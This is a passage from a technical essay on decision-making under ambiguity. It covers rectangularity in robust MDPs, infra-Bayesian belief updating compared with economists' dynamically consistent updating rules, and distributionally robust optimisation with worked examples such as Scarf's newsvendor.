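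Grand-Clément proves that no condition weaker than s-rectangularity lets the agent work backwards, if 𝒫 is compact and convex and the method has to work for every choice of rewards, starting probabilities and discount factor. One direction of the proof sets γ = 0, so that only the first step counts. The equation uses the worst transition probabilities for each state separately, so when the starting state is random, it gives the right answer only if a single member of 𝒫 is worst in all the states at once. If this holds for every choice of rewards, 𝒫 must contain every model that takes each state's transition probabilities from any of its members, which makes it s-rectangular.

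Another of Grand-Clément's theorems concerns policies that are best for *all* starting probabilities. For compact convex sets, with at least two states and two actions, such policies are guaranteed to exist only if the set is s-rectangular. In a simplified version of one of the examples, the agent makes one decision, and the unknown p can be anything from 0 to 1. In room 1 the agent receives 1 − p. In room 2 it can accept a bet worth 2p − 1 or refuse it and receive nothing. An agent that is sure to start in room 2 should refuse the bet, which could be worth −1. Now suppose the agent starts in either room with equal probability. Refusing then guarantees nothing, because p may be 1, but planning to decide by a fair coin toss whether to accept the bet guarantees an expected payoff of ¼ for every p. The best choice in room 2 depends on whether the agent might have started in room 1, just as the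 best colour to bet on in the three-colour urn depended on what yellow would have paid.

These theorems apply when the method must work for all rewards. Some non-rectangular sets remain manageable when rewards are restricted, for instance when they never depend on the next state.

Other recent work solves rectangular problems faster or produces better policies. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) study sets in which nature has a fixed budget in each state for moving the transition probabilities away from an estimate. Nature must share this budget among the actions, so it can't make all of them as bad as it could make any one of them. These sets are less pessimistic than (s,a)-rectangular sets but require a harder calculation at every step. Ho and colleagues reduce that calculation to a few much simpler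 ones. Their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than the best commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) considers how to choose between policies that tie in the worst case. In its example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another reaches it with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to ½. In the worst case ξ is 0 and the agent gets no reward whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. The second action is better for every other ξ, and at ξ = ½ with γ = 0.9 its total reward is about 6.2, against 4.5 for the first. From the policies with the best worst case, Abate and colleagues choose one that is undominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under all the possible transition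 probabilities and better under some. Such a policy always exists, and finding it adds little computation to robust value iteration. In the three-colour urn, where a maxmin agent is indifferent between "red" and "red or yellow", the same rule would select "red or yellow".

### The same condition from preferences

Economists arrived at rectangularity by asking when an ambiguity-averse agent sticks to its plans. In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider published *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, which describes an agent that has preferences at every time and after every history. They make these assumptions:

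- After any history, the agent cares only about what can still happen.
- Its preferences at that point satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.
- Its attitude to known risks never changes.
- It is dynamically consistent.
- It never has to update on an event that it considered impossible.

Epstein and Schneider prove that such an agent has a rectangular set of priors, updates each prior by Bayes' rule, and values a plan by the recursion

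$$V_t = u(c_t) + \beta \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}_t} E_m[V_{t+1}]$$

where u(cₜ) is the utility of what the agent consumes at time t, β is a discount factor, and 𝓜ₜ is the set of permitted distributions over what it learns next. For Epstein and Schneider, a set is rectangular if we can take the next-step probabilities from one member, take the probabilities after each possible result from any other members, and always get another member of the set. Iyengar took the word from them. Their condition applies to a tree of histories. A robust MDP is the special case in which nature's options at each point depend only on the current state and action.

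Without the condition, the agent can depart from its own plan, as the two-run machine shows. Suppose that after the first run someone will offer the agent 0.5 in exchange for the second run's payout. In advance, refusing is worth 1 in total and accepting is worth 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the agent plans to refuse. But the two results are independent under each fixed p, so after the first run the second is worth only 0.2 to the agent, and it accepts the offer.

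An agent can avoid such reversals by enlarging its set, but it may have to discard known facts. Suppose the agent will learn whether a ball from the three-colour urn is yellow. In its original set, the probability of yellow is between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of red if the ball is not yellow is between 1/3 and 1. A rectangular set must allow every combination of these probabilities. One combination gives yellow a probability of 0 and makes red certain otherwise, even though the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. A $100 bet on "black or yellow" is now worth $0 instead of $66⅔, while the same bet on "red or yellow" is still worth $33⅓. The agent no longer changes its mind when it learns whether the ball is yellow, but it also no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. This illustrates Siniscalchi's point that keeping both consequentialism and dynamic consistency restricts ambiguity.

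### Shapley's games

The contraction argument is older than robust MDPs. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley defined *stochastic games*, in which two players each choose an action in the current state. Their choices determine a payment from one player to the other and the probabilities of the next state. Every step has some chance of ending the game, which has the same effect as discounting. Shapley proved that each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. His proof uses an operation like T, with the minimax value of a one-step game in place of the maximum and minimum.

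According to Appel and Kosoy, a robust MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game in which the agent chooses the action and nature chooses a distribution from the permitted set. Grand-Clément matches s-rectangular sets to Shapley's games, in which the players move at the same time, and (s,a)-rectangular sets to games in which nature moves after seeing the action. Satia and Lave noticed the resemblance to Shapley's games in 1973, and Le Tallec used Shapley's results to prove that for convex s-rectangular sets it does not matter whether the agent or nature commits first.

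### Infra-MDPs and beliefs about whole histories

An *infra-MDP* is an MDP whose transition kernel (the rule that maps a state and an action to a belief about the next state) returns an infradistribution instead of a single distribution. If the kernel always returns a credal set, and nature can make a new choice from it at every step, the infra-MDP is an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP. All the results for (s,a)-rectangular sets then apply, including the existence of a deterministic optimal policy, which suits the infra-Bayesian preference for deterministic policies.

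An infra-MDP can also represent an s-rectangular set. We treat each probability distribution over the original actions as a single action, and let the next state record which original action was drawn. Nature then chooses its response knowing the distribution but not which action is drawn.

The table classifies some infra-Bayesian hypotheses by the choices they leave to nature. The classification is derived from the definitions above.

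| Hypothesis | What nature chooses | Is it a rectangular robust MDP? |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-MDP with credal sets | A distribution for each state and action, afresh at each step | Yes |
| "Every other bit is a 0" | The odd-numbered bits, in any way | Yes, with one state for odd positions and one for even |
| A model in Appel and Kosoy's repeated decisions | A distribution for each action, afresh in each round | Yes, if each round counts as one step |
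| An urn with a fixed but unknown proportion of red balls | One proportion for all draws | No |
| Infra-MDP with bonuses or scales | A distribution together with its bonus and scale | No, though a similar equation holds |

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, an action can be a policy for an entire episode, and an observation can be everything that happens in the episode, so a single model can link the steps within an episode. If one episode contains both runs of the machine, the model can require the same p for both, in which case the model's value is 1. But nature may still pick a new p for the next episode. To express that p never changes, the agent needs a separate model for each p and has to learn which one is true.

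Any belief about whole histories becomes rectangular if we treat the agent's policy as one action and the history as one result. This gives the correct worst case but saves no computation, because the agent must still compare complete plans.

Bonuses cause no difficulty for the contraction argument if every scale λ is 1, as in variational preferences. Raising all future values by δ then raises the worst case by exactly δ, and discounting shrinks the change to γδ. A scale above 1 can defeat the discounting. Take the infradistribution from the earlier example that values a sure payoff t at the smaller of 2t and 1, and suppose a single state pays nothing for ever. With γ = 0.9 the equation is

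$$v = 0.9 \min(2v, 1)$$

and it has two solutions, 0 and 0.9. Value iteration stays at 0 if it starts there, and settles at 0.9 if it starts from 1. The contraction argument still works if γ times the largest scale is below 1.

An *infra-POMDP* (PO for "partially observable") adds hidden states to an infra-MDP. The agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. Hidden states can link nature's choices at different times. For the two-run machine, suppose nature chooses a hidden state at the start, either "p = 0.2" or "p = 0.8", and everything after that has known probabilities. Nature then makes only one choice, and the worst case is 1, the correct value.

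In an infra-POMDP, nature's choices are rectangular over the hidden states, but the agent can't plan state by state because it has to act the same way in hidden states it can't tell apart. It must plan over histories of observations, and nature's choices are usually not rectangular over these. To keep to its best plan, such an agent needs the record of forgone gains that infra-Bayesian updating stores in the bonuses.

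## Was the infra-Bayesian rule for updating beliefs new?

Diffractor and Vanessa motivate their update rule with an example. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In COPY, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the agent says, but after heads it is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

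| Answer after heads | Answer after tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set. Heads was equally likely in both environments, so both remain possible. Each answer yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the worst case is 0 for either answer, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

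A small change turns this tie into a reversal. If REVERSE HEADS gave a reward of 0.1 for saying "heads" after heads, the conditioned agent would say "heads", because its worst case would then be 0.1 instead of 0. In advance, however, the plan of matching the coin would be worth 0.3, compared with 0.5 for always saying "tails".

Conditioning goes wrong because it discards what the agent would have earned after tails. Those earnings contribute 0.5 to the plan's value in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent has more reason to guard against REVERSE HEADS.

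### Recording the other branch

Kosoy and Appel keep this information in the constant b of each a-measure. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives the first step of the update as

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

For each outcome, L is the probability that it would have produced the observation. For a simple event, L is 1 inside the event and 0 outside it. The function g is the payoff that the agent's plan would have earned on outcomes outside the event. The measure λμL is λμ with each outcome's weight multiplied by L, and μ((1−L)g) is the expected value of (1−L)g under μ.

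In the example, suppose the plan is to say "tails" if the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, each environment's measure keeps half its weight, and b becomes 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its value is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its value is 0.5. These are the values the two plans had in advance.

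The second step is the usual renormalisation. On the observed branch, payoffs of 0 and 1 are worth 0.25 and 0.75, so the agent subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides by 0.5. "Heads" is now worth 0 and "tails" 0.5. The same subtraction and division apply to every option, so they can't change the order. Together, the two steps give a payoff function f the value

$$E(f \mid L, g) = \frac{E(Lf + (1-L)g) - E((1-L)g)}{E(L + (1-L)g) - E((1-L)g)}$$

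If E comes from a single distribution μ, expectations add, so the terms containing g cancel and leave E_μ[Lf]/E_μ[L], which is Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the terms need not cancel, because g affects which distribution is worst.

The agent therefore has to have a plan before it updates. If it had planned to say "heads" after tails, the constants would be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Before renormalisation, "heads" would then be worth 0.25 and "tails" would be worth 0, so the agent would say "heads", which is the best way to continue that plan even though the plan is bad. Updating by this rule keeps an agent from abandoning a good plan but doesn't help it find one.

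### Conditioning every distribution

Walley's *generalised Bayes rule* ignores the other branch. It asks what the agent would pay for a gamble X if the purchase is called off, with a full refund, unless event A occurs. The price c solves

$$\underline{E}\big[1_A (X - c)\big] = 0$$

where 1_A is 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. Under a distribution p, the expected value of 1_A(X − c) is p(A) times the difference between X's conditional expectation and c. If every distribution in the set gives A a positive probability, the smallest of these numbers is zero exactly when c is the lowest conditional expectation. Walley's rule then amounts to conditioning every distribution. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002) derives the same procedure from axioms on preferences.

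One strange consequence is *dilation*, in which a precise probability becomes imprecise whatever the agent observes. Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Someone also draws a ball, independently, from an urn of red and black balls in which the proportion q of red balls is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then hears only whether the two results match, meaning heads with red or tails with black. The probability of a match is ½ for every q. After a match, the probability of heads is q, and after a mismatch it is 1 − q. Either report widens the probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and cuts the value of the bet from $50 to $40.

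If someone then offers $45 for the bet, the conditioned agent sells it after either report, even though it knew in advance that keeping the bet was worth 50. An infra-Bayesian agent that planned to keep the bet keeps it. After a match, it values selling at 22.5 (half of 45) plus the 50(1 − q) that the bet would have contributed after a mismatch. In the worst case, q = 0.6, this total is 42.5, which is less than the 50 from keeping the bet.

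### What to put in the missing branch

Comparing options while holding the other branch fixed is a much older idea than infra-Bayesianism. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, choose a reference act h. After event A, their agent prefers f to f′ if, in advance, it would have preferred "f on A and h elsewhere" to "f′ on A and h elsewhere". Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, attribute the same comparison to Machina and Schmeidler (1992), who take h to be the act the agent originally chose. If g is the utility of h, this comparison ranks options exactly as the infra-Bayesian formula does, because that formula only shifts and rescales the value assigned in advance.

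Several familiar updating rules differ only in the payoff they assign outside the event. Assigning the best possible payoff gives the *Dempster–Shafer rule* for capacities. Hanany and Klibanoff note that Gilboa and Schmeidler showed this rule is the same as *maximum-likelihood updating* when the set of priors is the core of a convex capacity. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the observation its highest probability, then conditions those. Assigning the worst payoff gives what economists call the optimistic rule. Walley's rule also fits this pattern if the payoff outside the event is the conditional price c, because E(X on A, c elsewhere) = c has the same solution as his equation.

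Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey compared the optimistic, Dempster–Shafer and generalised Bayesian rules for a class of capacities that allows both optimism and pessimism. Only the generalised Bayesian rule preserved the agent's degree of relative optimism, while the other two made the agent fully optimistic or fully pessimistic. A rule that always uses the best or worst payoff outside the event determines the agent's attitude to the news. In the infra-Bayesian rule, the payoff outside the event, g, is supposed to come from the agent's plan.

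Hanany and Klibanoff test such rules on a three-colour urn. With the colours named as in Ellsberg's version, red has probability 1/3, and black has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. The agent learns that the ball is not yellow and then bets 1 on red or black. Yellow would have paid nothing in one problem and 1 in the other. The table gives the value of the bet on red, then the bet on black, with the infra-Bayesian row calculated from the formula above.

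| Method | Yellow would have paid 0 | Yellow would have paid 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole plan in advance | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.58, 0.67 |
| Conditioning every distribution | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.44, 0.43 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's rule with the largest set | 0.50, 0.43 | 0.44, 0.50 |
| Infra-Bayesian rule | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.44, 0.56 |

The best plan is to choose red in the first problem and black in the second. Conditioning every distribution reverses the second choice, and maximum likelihood reverses the first. Any rule that treats the two problems alike must reverse one of these choices.

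### Updates that depend on the menu

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the agent's beliefs as ordinary sets of priors. They choose which priors to condition so that the original plan remains best among the feasible acts that match its payoffs outside the event. If yellow would have paid nothing, red's probability after the news ranges from 1/2 to 4/7 in their largest permitted set. If yellow would have paid 1, it ranges from 4/9 to 1/2.

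Hanany and Klibanoff show that one updated belief can't always serve both problems, even though both ranges contain ½. They add a third option that pays 19/36 on red or black and leaves the payoff on yellow unchanged. The best plans stay the same, but the probability of red must now be at least 19/36 in the first problem and at most 17/36 in the second. They also prove that no rule that produces a set of priors can protect every optimal plan unless it depends on the menu of feasible acts, and not only on the event and the chosen plan.

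A set of priors also cannot preserve the agent's whole ranking. Let (x, y) denote an act that pays x on red, y on black and 1 on yellow. In one of Hanany and Klibanoff's examples, the agent chooses (5, 3) from a menu that also contains (4.25, 4) and (5.75, 2), and all three are equally good in advance. To keep (5, 3) at least as good as the other two after the news, the agent must evaluate them with a probability of exactly 4/7 for red. With that probability, (6.75, 0) is worth 3.86 and (4, 3) is worth 3.57, although both were worth 2.5 in advance.

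The conflict arises because the worst distribution changes at different points before and after updating. Before updating, the worst distribution has few black balls if black pays more than yellow, and many if it pays less, so it changes at y = 1. An updated set of priors covers only red and black, so its worst member can change only where those two colours pay the same.

A-measures can keep the change in the right place. Before renormalisation, the two extreme distributions become

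$$\tfrac13 x + \tfrac14 y + \tfrac5{12} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac13 x + \tfrac5{12} y + \tfrac14$$

which are equal at y = 1. The smaller of the two is 2.5 for both (6.75, 0) and (4, 3). The infra-Bayesian rule thus preserves the ranking of all acts that pay the same on yellow, and it needs no menu. In exchange, the updated belief is no longer a set of probabilities.

Economists had mostly required updated preferences to stay in the original class. Hanany and Klibanoff describe the failure to find an updated set of priors as the *non-existence* of a rule. They also cite Epstein and Le Breton, who showed in 1993 that Machina and Schmeidler's comparison rules out Ellsberg's choices if preferences before and after the news must both satisfy all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle. Kosoy and Appel instead enlarged the class of beliefs.

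### Are infradistributions the right enlargement?

We can check this by updating a credal set, in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. The result depends on the observation and on g:

- If every distribution gives the observation the same probability, every scale is still 1 after renormalisation, and only the constants differ. In the coin example, COPY ends with b = 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS with b = 0. This is a variational preference.
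- If g is 0 everywhere, every b is still 0, but the scales can differ. The result is a homogeneous infradistribution.
- If g is 1 everywhere, λ + b = 1 for every distribution, with λ equal to the observation's probability under that distribution divided by its highest probability in the set. The result is cohomogeneous.

So one observation can move a maxmin agent into any of these three classes, and a second observation with a different g can move it out again. Kosoy and Appel proved that updating an infradistribution gives another infradistribution unless the renormalisation fails. They also proved that, if g stays the same, updating on two events in turn has the same effect as updating once on both.

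Conversely, every infradistribution with bounded scales is the update of some credal set, at least when there are finitely many outcomes. The proof is a short construction.

1. We can ignore a-measures with b above 1, since no payoff function has a value above 1. Choose a number K at least as large as every remaining λ + b.
2. Add two outcomes, "good" and "bad", with g equal to 1 on the first and 0 on the second.
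3. Turn each a-measure (λμ, b) into a probability distribution that gives λμ/K to the original outcomes, b/K to "good", and the rest to "bad".
4. Let the agent learn that neither new outcome occurred. The first step of the update turns each distribution into (λμ/K, b/K), and renormalising removes the K.

For example, the belief that favoured policy P had a bonus of 0 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, on a scale from 0 to 1. If K = 1.5, one distribution gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 and "bad" 1/3, while the other gives state 2 a probability of 2/3 and "good" 1/3. A maxmin agent with these two distributions acquires the belief that favours P when it learns that neither "good" nor "bad" occurred, and the bonus is what the agent might have won if "good" had occurred.

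Infradistributions with bounded scales are therefore exactly the beliefs that a maxmin agent can reach by updating this way. No smaller class that contains the credal sets is closed under this update.

Closure alone is a modest achievement, though, because fixing some of the payoffs in a monotone, concave function leaves a monotone, concave function of the others. Broad classes of ambiguity-averse preferences are nearly closed for the same reason. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) characterises dynamically consistent update rules for ambiguity-averse preferences in general and extends the result to models based on regret. An earlier version of the paper applies the result to the smooth ambiguity model.

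Kosoy and Appel's more specific contribution is a representation in which the agent can update each a-measure separately. The first step of the update is linear, so it creates no new corners in the set, and a program needs to update only the corners it already stores. Economists also had practical methods. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom give algorithms for maxmin agents in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (2011) that they describe as easy to implement, but these take the feasible set, the original plan, or both as inputs. The infra-Bayesian program needs the payoffs on the branch that the observation ruled out only once, when it adds them to b.

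The 2020 claim is therefore too broad if it covers dynamically consistent updating for sets of probabilities, which Hanany and Klibanoff had published in 2007. It is more defensible for the scale and constant that the infra-Bayesian rule attaches to each distribution and carries from one observation to the next. None of these earlier rules does this, although the comparison of acts was at least 28 years old.

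### Learning when the payoffs matter

The infra-Bayesian rule can also learn from complete ignorance, but only for some values of g. Suppose the agent allows any probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis H, then makes an observation that is twice as likely if H is true. If the agent conditions every distribution, the probability of H still ranges from 0 to 1, so a bet on H stays worth 0. This is called belief inertia. Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the distribution that made the observation most probable, so it becomes certain of H after one observation. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes a more general rule that avoids these problems by first giving up the conditional beliefs in which the agent has least confidence.

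Under the infra-Bayesian rule with g = 0, the bet on H is still worth 0 after any number of such observations. With g = 1, the same evidence makes it worth ½ after one observation and about 0.999 after ten. This happens because the agent would probably have received the best payoff under a distribution that made the observation unlikely, so the rule adds a large constant to that distribution, which then stops being the worst case.

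The same thing happens to an agent with a prior over several hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel proved a version of Bayes' theorem in which the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the denominator of the update formula for that hypothesis. They interpret the denominator as how much the agent has at stake in the observed branch. For a credal set, it is the lowest probability of the observation if g is 0, and the highest if g is 1.

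Suppose the agent that gives weight 0.8 to "the draws are fair" and 0.2 to "anything may happen" sees ten draws. Any particular sequence has a probability of 1/1024 under the first hypothesis and anywhere from 0 to 1 under the second. The second hypothesis ends up with none of the weight if g = 0 and 99.6% of it if g = 1. These weights are useful for carrying out a plan, but they should not be read as the agent's opinion about whether the draws are fair.

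### What the agent gives up

An agent with Ellsberg's preferences can't always combine dynamic consistency with consequentialism (ignoring branches it can no longer reach). Hanany and Klibanoff add a third property, *reduction*, under which the agent cares only about the outcome its plan gives in each state, not about when it learns things. Under standard assumptions, an agent with all three properties for every event maximises expected utility with a single prior.

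Infra-Bayesian agents give up consequentialism, as do Hanany and Klibanoff's. Gul and Pesendorfer keep it in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (2018). Their agent plans backwards, ignores unreached branches and never changes its preferences, but may care about when uncertainty is resolved. Epstein and Schneider keep all three properties by requiring consistency only for rectangular sets and one fixed sequence of observations. With such a set, what happens on the observed branch affects a plan's value only through the plan's lowest conditional expectation there. Conditioning and the infra-Bayesian rule then rank options identically, provided that outcomes on that branch can still affect the plan's value.

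Siniscalchi would rather give up dynamic consistency. His 2006 paper studied agents that foresee their own changes of mind and plan around them. Hanany and Klibanoff object that such an agent can't make Ellsberg's choices in the urn problem with news, because it must choose the same colour regardless of what the bet would have paid on yellow.

An infra-Bayesian agent can make those choices because a prize it can no longer win still affects what it does, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing its original plan as well as its evidence.

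## How does distributionally robust optimisation choose its set of distributions?

An agent that decides only once has nothing to update, but it still needs a set of distributions. Operations researchers study how to choose one under the name of *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). The agent picks a decision x before it learns an uncertain quantity Z, such as next week's demand, and then suffers a loss ℓ(x, Z). It knows only that the distribution of Z belongs to an *ambiguity set* 𝒫, and it solves

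$$\min_x \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; E_P[\ell(x, Z)]$$

Like Gamma-minimax, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is maxmin expected utility stated in terms of losses, so it matches the infra-Bayesian rule for crisp beliefs. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) cites Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory as a foundation of the field. But Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the set of distributions from an agent's preferences, while in DRO the modeller builds it from known facts and data.

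### A newsvendor who knows two numbers

In 1958, Herbert Scarf published what many regard as the first paper on distributionally robust optimisation. In a simple example of the problem he studied, a newsvendor buys newspapers for 1 each, sells them for 5, and cannot return unsold copies. Daily demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If demand is normally distributed, the newsvendor should add copies as long as the chance of selling the next one is above 1/5, which gives an order of about 117. Scarf's newsvendor knows only the mean and standard deviation, so he considers every demand distribution that has them and orders 115, the quantity with the highest worst-case expected profit.

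To see why, write the profit from an order of 115 as 5D − 115 − 5 max(D − 115, 0). The last term is the revenue lost when papers run out. Its expected value depends on the distribution, but we can bound it with a quadratic:

$$\max(D - 115,\, 0) \;\le\; \frac{(D-90)^2}{100}$$

This holds for every D, because the right-hand side is never negative and exceeds D − 115 by (D − 140)²/100. The expected value of the quadratic is (20² + 10²)/100 = 5 under every permitted distribution. The expected profit is therefore at least 500 − 115 − 25 = 360.

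No order can guarantee more. Suppose demand is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2, which gives the right mean and standard deviation. Every order from 90 to 140 then has an expected profit of exactly 360, and all others do worse. For mean μ, standard deviation σ, price p and cost c, the same argument gives

$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right)$$

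With these numbers, q = 100 + 10 × (2 − 0.5) = 115. The formula applies if p/c is above 1 + σ²/μ², which is 1.04 here. Below that, the newsvendor should order nothing.

If demand really is normal, the cautious order of 115 earns 371.9 on average, almost as much as the 372.0 from the best order. Its guarantee is also only slightly better than the 359.9 guaranteed by an order of 117. The two approaches differ more when the margin is thin. At a price of 1.03, a newsvendor who assumes normal demand orders about 62 papers, while Scarf's newsvendor orders none, because 62 papers could lose about 0.7 on average.

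Some critics call the model too conservative because its worst case is a distribution with only a few possible values. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, reply that the order quantity is what matters in practice. We can also ask which single distribution would lead an ordinary newsvendor to Scarf's order at every price above 1.04. By the formula, it is the one with

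$$P(D \le q) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{q-100}{\sqrt{(q-100)^2 + 400}}\right)$$

This distribution has such a heavy upper tail that its variance is infinite. An observer who saw only the orders could infer a distribution that the newsvendor has ruled out.

### Why duality makes the problem solvable

Finding the worst distribution is a problem with infinitely many unknowns. Its *dual* problem has only three, the coefficients of the quadratic λ₀ + λ₁D + λ₂D². We choose them to minimise the quadratic's expected value while keeping the quadratic at least as high as the loss for every D. The expected value of any such quadratic is an upper bound on the worst expected loss, and under mild conditions the lowest bound is exact.

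This is the same calculation as Walley's natural extension. A newsvendor who knows the mean and variance of demand has a fair price for D and for D², and the dual problem finds the cheapest package of these gambles that covers the loss. (Walley's gambles are bounded, so demand would need an upper limit.)

Scarf used a *moment set*, which contains every distribution for which the averages of certain quantities have given values or lie in given ranges. If the agent knows only which outcomes are possible, it considers the worst one, as with the beliefs that Kosoy and Appel call sharp. If it has only estimates of the mean and variance, it can allow a range for each. Problems with conditions on means and variances are often easy to solve, but conditions on higher powers of Z generally make them NP-hard.

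Kuhn and colleagues point out a statistical weakness of moment sets. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set doesn't shrink to the true distribution even when the agent knows both moments exactly. For example, Scarf's newsvendor would still guard against demands of 90 and 140 after observing a century of normal demand.

### Balls around the data

Another approach starts from the *empirical distribution* P̂, which gives each of N past observations probability 1/N, and allows every distribution within some distance r of it. The choice of distance measure determines which errors the agent guards against.

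A *divergence ball* compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. With relative entropy R, the ball contains every P with R(P‖P̂) ≤ r, which is Hansen and Sargent's constrained model centred on data. The earlier calculation with the entropy penalty also gives a dual problem here, with only one unknown:

$$\sup_{R(P\|\hat P) \le r} E_P[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\theta > 0}\; \Big(\theta r + \theta \ln E_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell/\theta}\big]\Big)$$

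R(P‖P̂) is infinite if P allows any outcome missing from the data, so a ball of any finite radius can only reweight the outcomes already observed. If the newsvendor has seen demands of 70, 100, 110 and 120, for example, no distribution in the ball allows a demand of 90. Reversing the order of the two distributions allows new outcomes, but giving some probability to a demand of 121 then increases the divergence as much as giving the same probability to a demand of 10,000.

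The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for how far apart outcomes are. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the type-1 distance is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. A ball of radius 2 around the four demands includes the case where 70 becomes 62 and the others stay the same, since the average movement is 8/4 = 2. Scarf's worst case of 90 and 140 is outside the ball, at a distance of 18.

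The dual problem now introduces a price λ for each unit of movement:

$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big(\lambda r + \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sup_z \big[\ell(x,z) - \lambda\,|z - z_i|\big]\Big)$$

Nature chooses where to move each observation zᵢ, given the penalty for moving it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed that under mild assumptions the whole decision problem becomes a finite convex program, and in many cases a linear one. Earlier methods relied on global optimisation, which quickly became too slow.

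Suppose the loss changes by at most L when z moves by one unit. L is then a *Lipschitz constant* of the loss. At a price of λ = L, nature gains nothing by moving any observation, so

$$\sup_{W_1(P, \hat P) \le r} E_P[\ell(x,Z)] \;\le\; E_{\hat P}[\ell(x,Z)] + rL$$

where L is the smallest such constant. The two sides are equal if the loss is convex in z and z can be any real number or vector. The slope of a convex loss gets as close as we like to L far enough out in some direction, so nature can move a tiny share of the probability a very long way. In logistic regression, L is the size of the weight vector, so the robust problem adds a penalty for large weights. Statisticians were already using such penalties to prevent overfitting.

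The newsvendor's demand cannot fall below zero, but the equality still holds for small r. With the four observed demands, the best order is 120, which would have earned 380 a day. Lowering demand by one unit can reduce the profit by 5, so a radius of 2 reduces the guarantee to 370. The reduction is the same for every order from 70 upwards, so the best order is still 120.

Under the type-∞ distance, nature may instead move *each* observation by at most 2, so it lowers all four demands. The best order is then 118, which guarantees 372. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) also contrasts these two distances, and argues that the wide variety of distributions in a type-1 ball has a downside that researchers mention less often.

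### How large should the ball be?

The simplest approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution P₀ with, say, 95% probability. With that probability, for every decision, including the one the agent picks after seeing the data, the worst expected loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss. This requires no further assumptions about the loss or the number of decisions.

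The radius of a Wasserstein ball can be chosen using a theorem of Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from P₀ and that P₀ has light tails, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare. If Z has d > 2 dimensions, the type-1 radius can shrink in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for ten dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues describe this rate as essentially the best possible. In one dimension, halving the radius takes four times as much data.

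But the agent only needs to bound its expected loss, which is easier than locating P₀. In linear prediction, the loss depends on Z through a single weighted sum, so the radius can be proportional to 1/√N in any number of dimensions. Jose Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro showed that if the radius shrinks faster than this, large-sample behaviour is the same as if the agent had trusted the data, and that if it shrinks more slowly, the caution added by the ball outweighs the sampling error.

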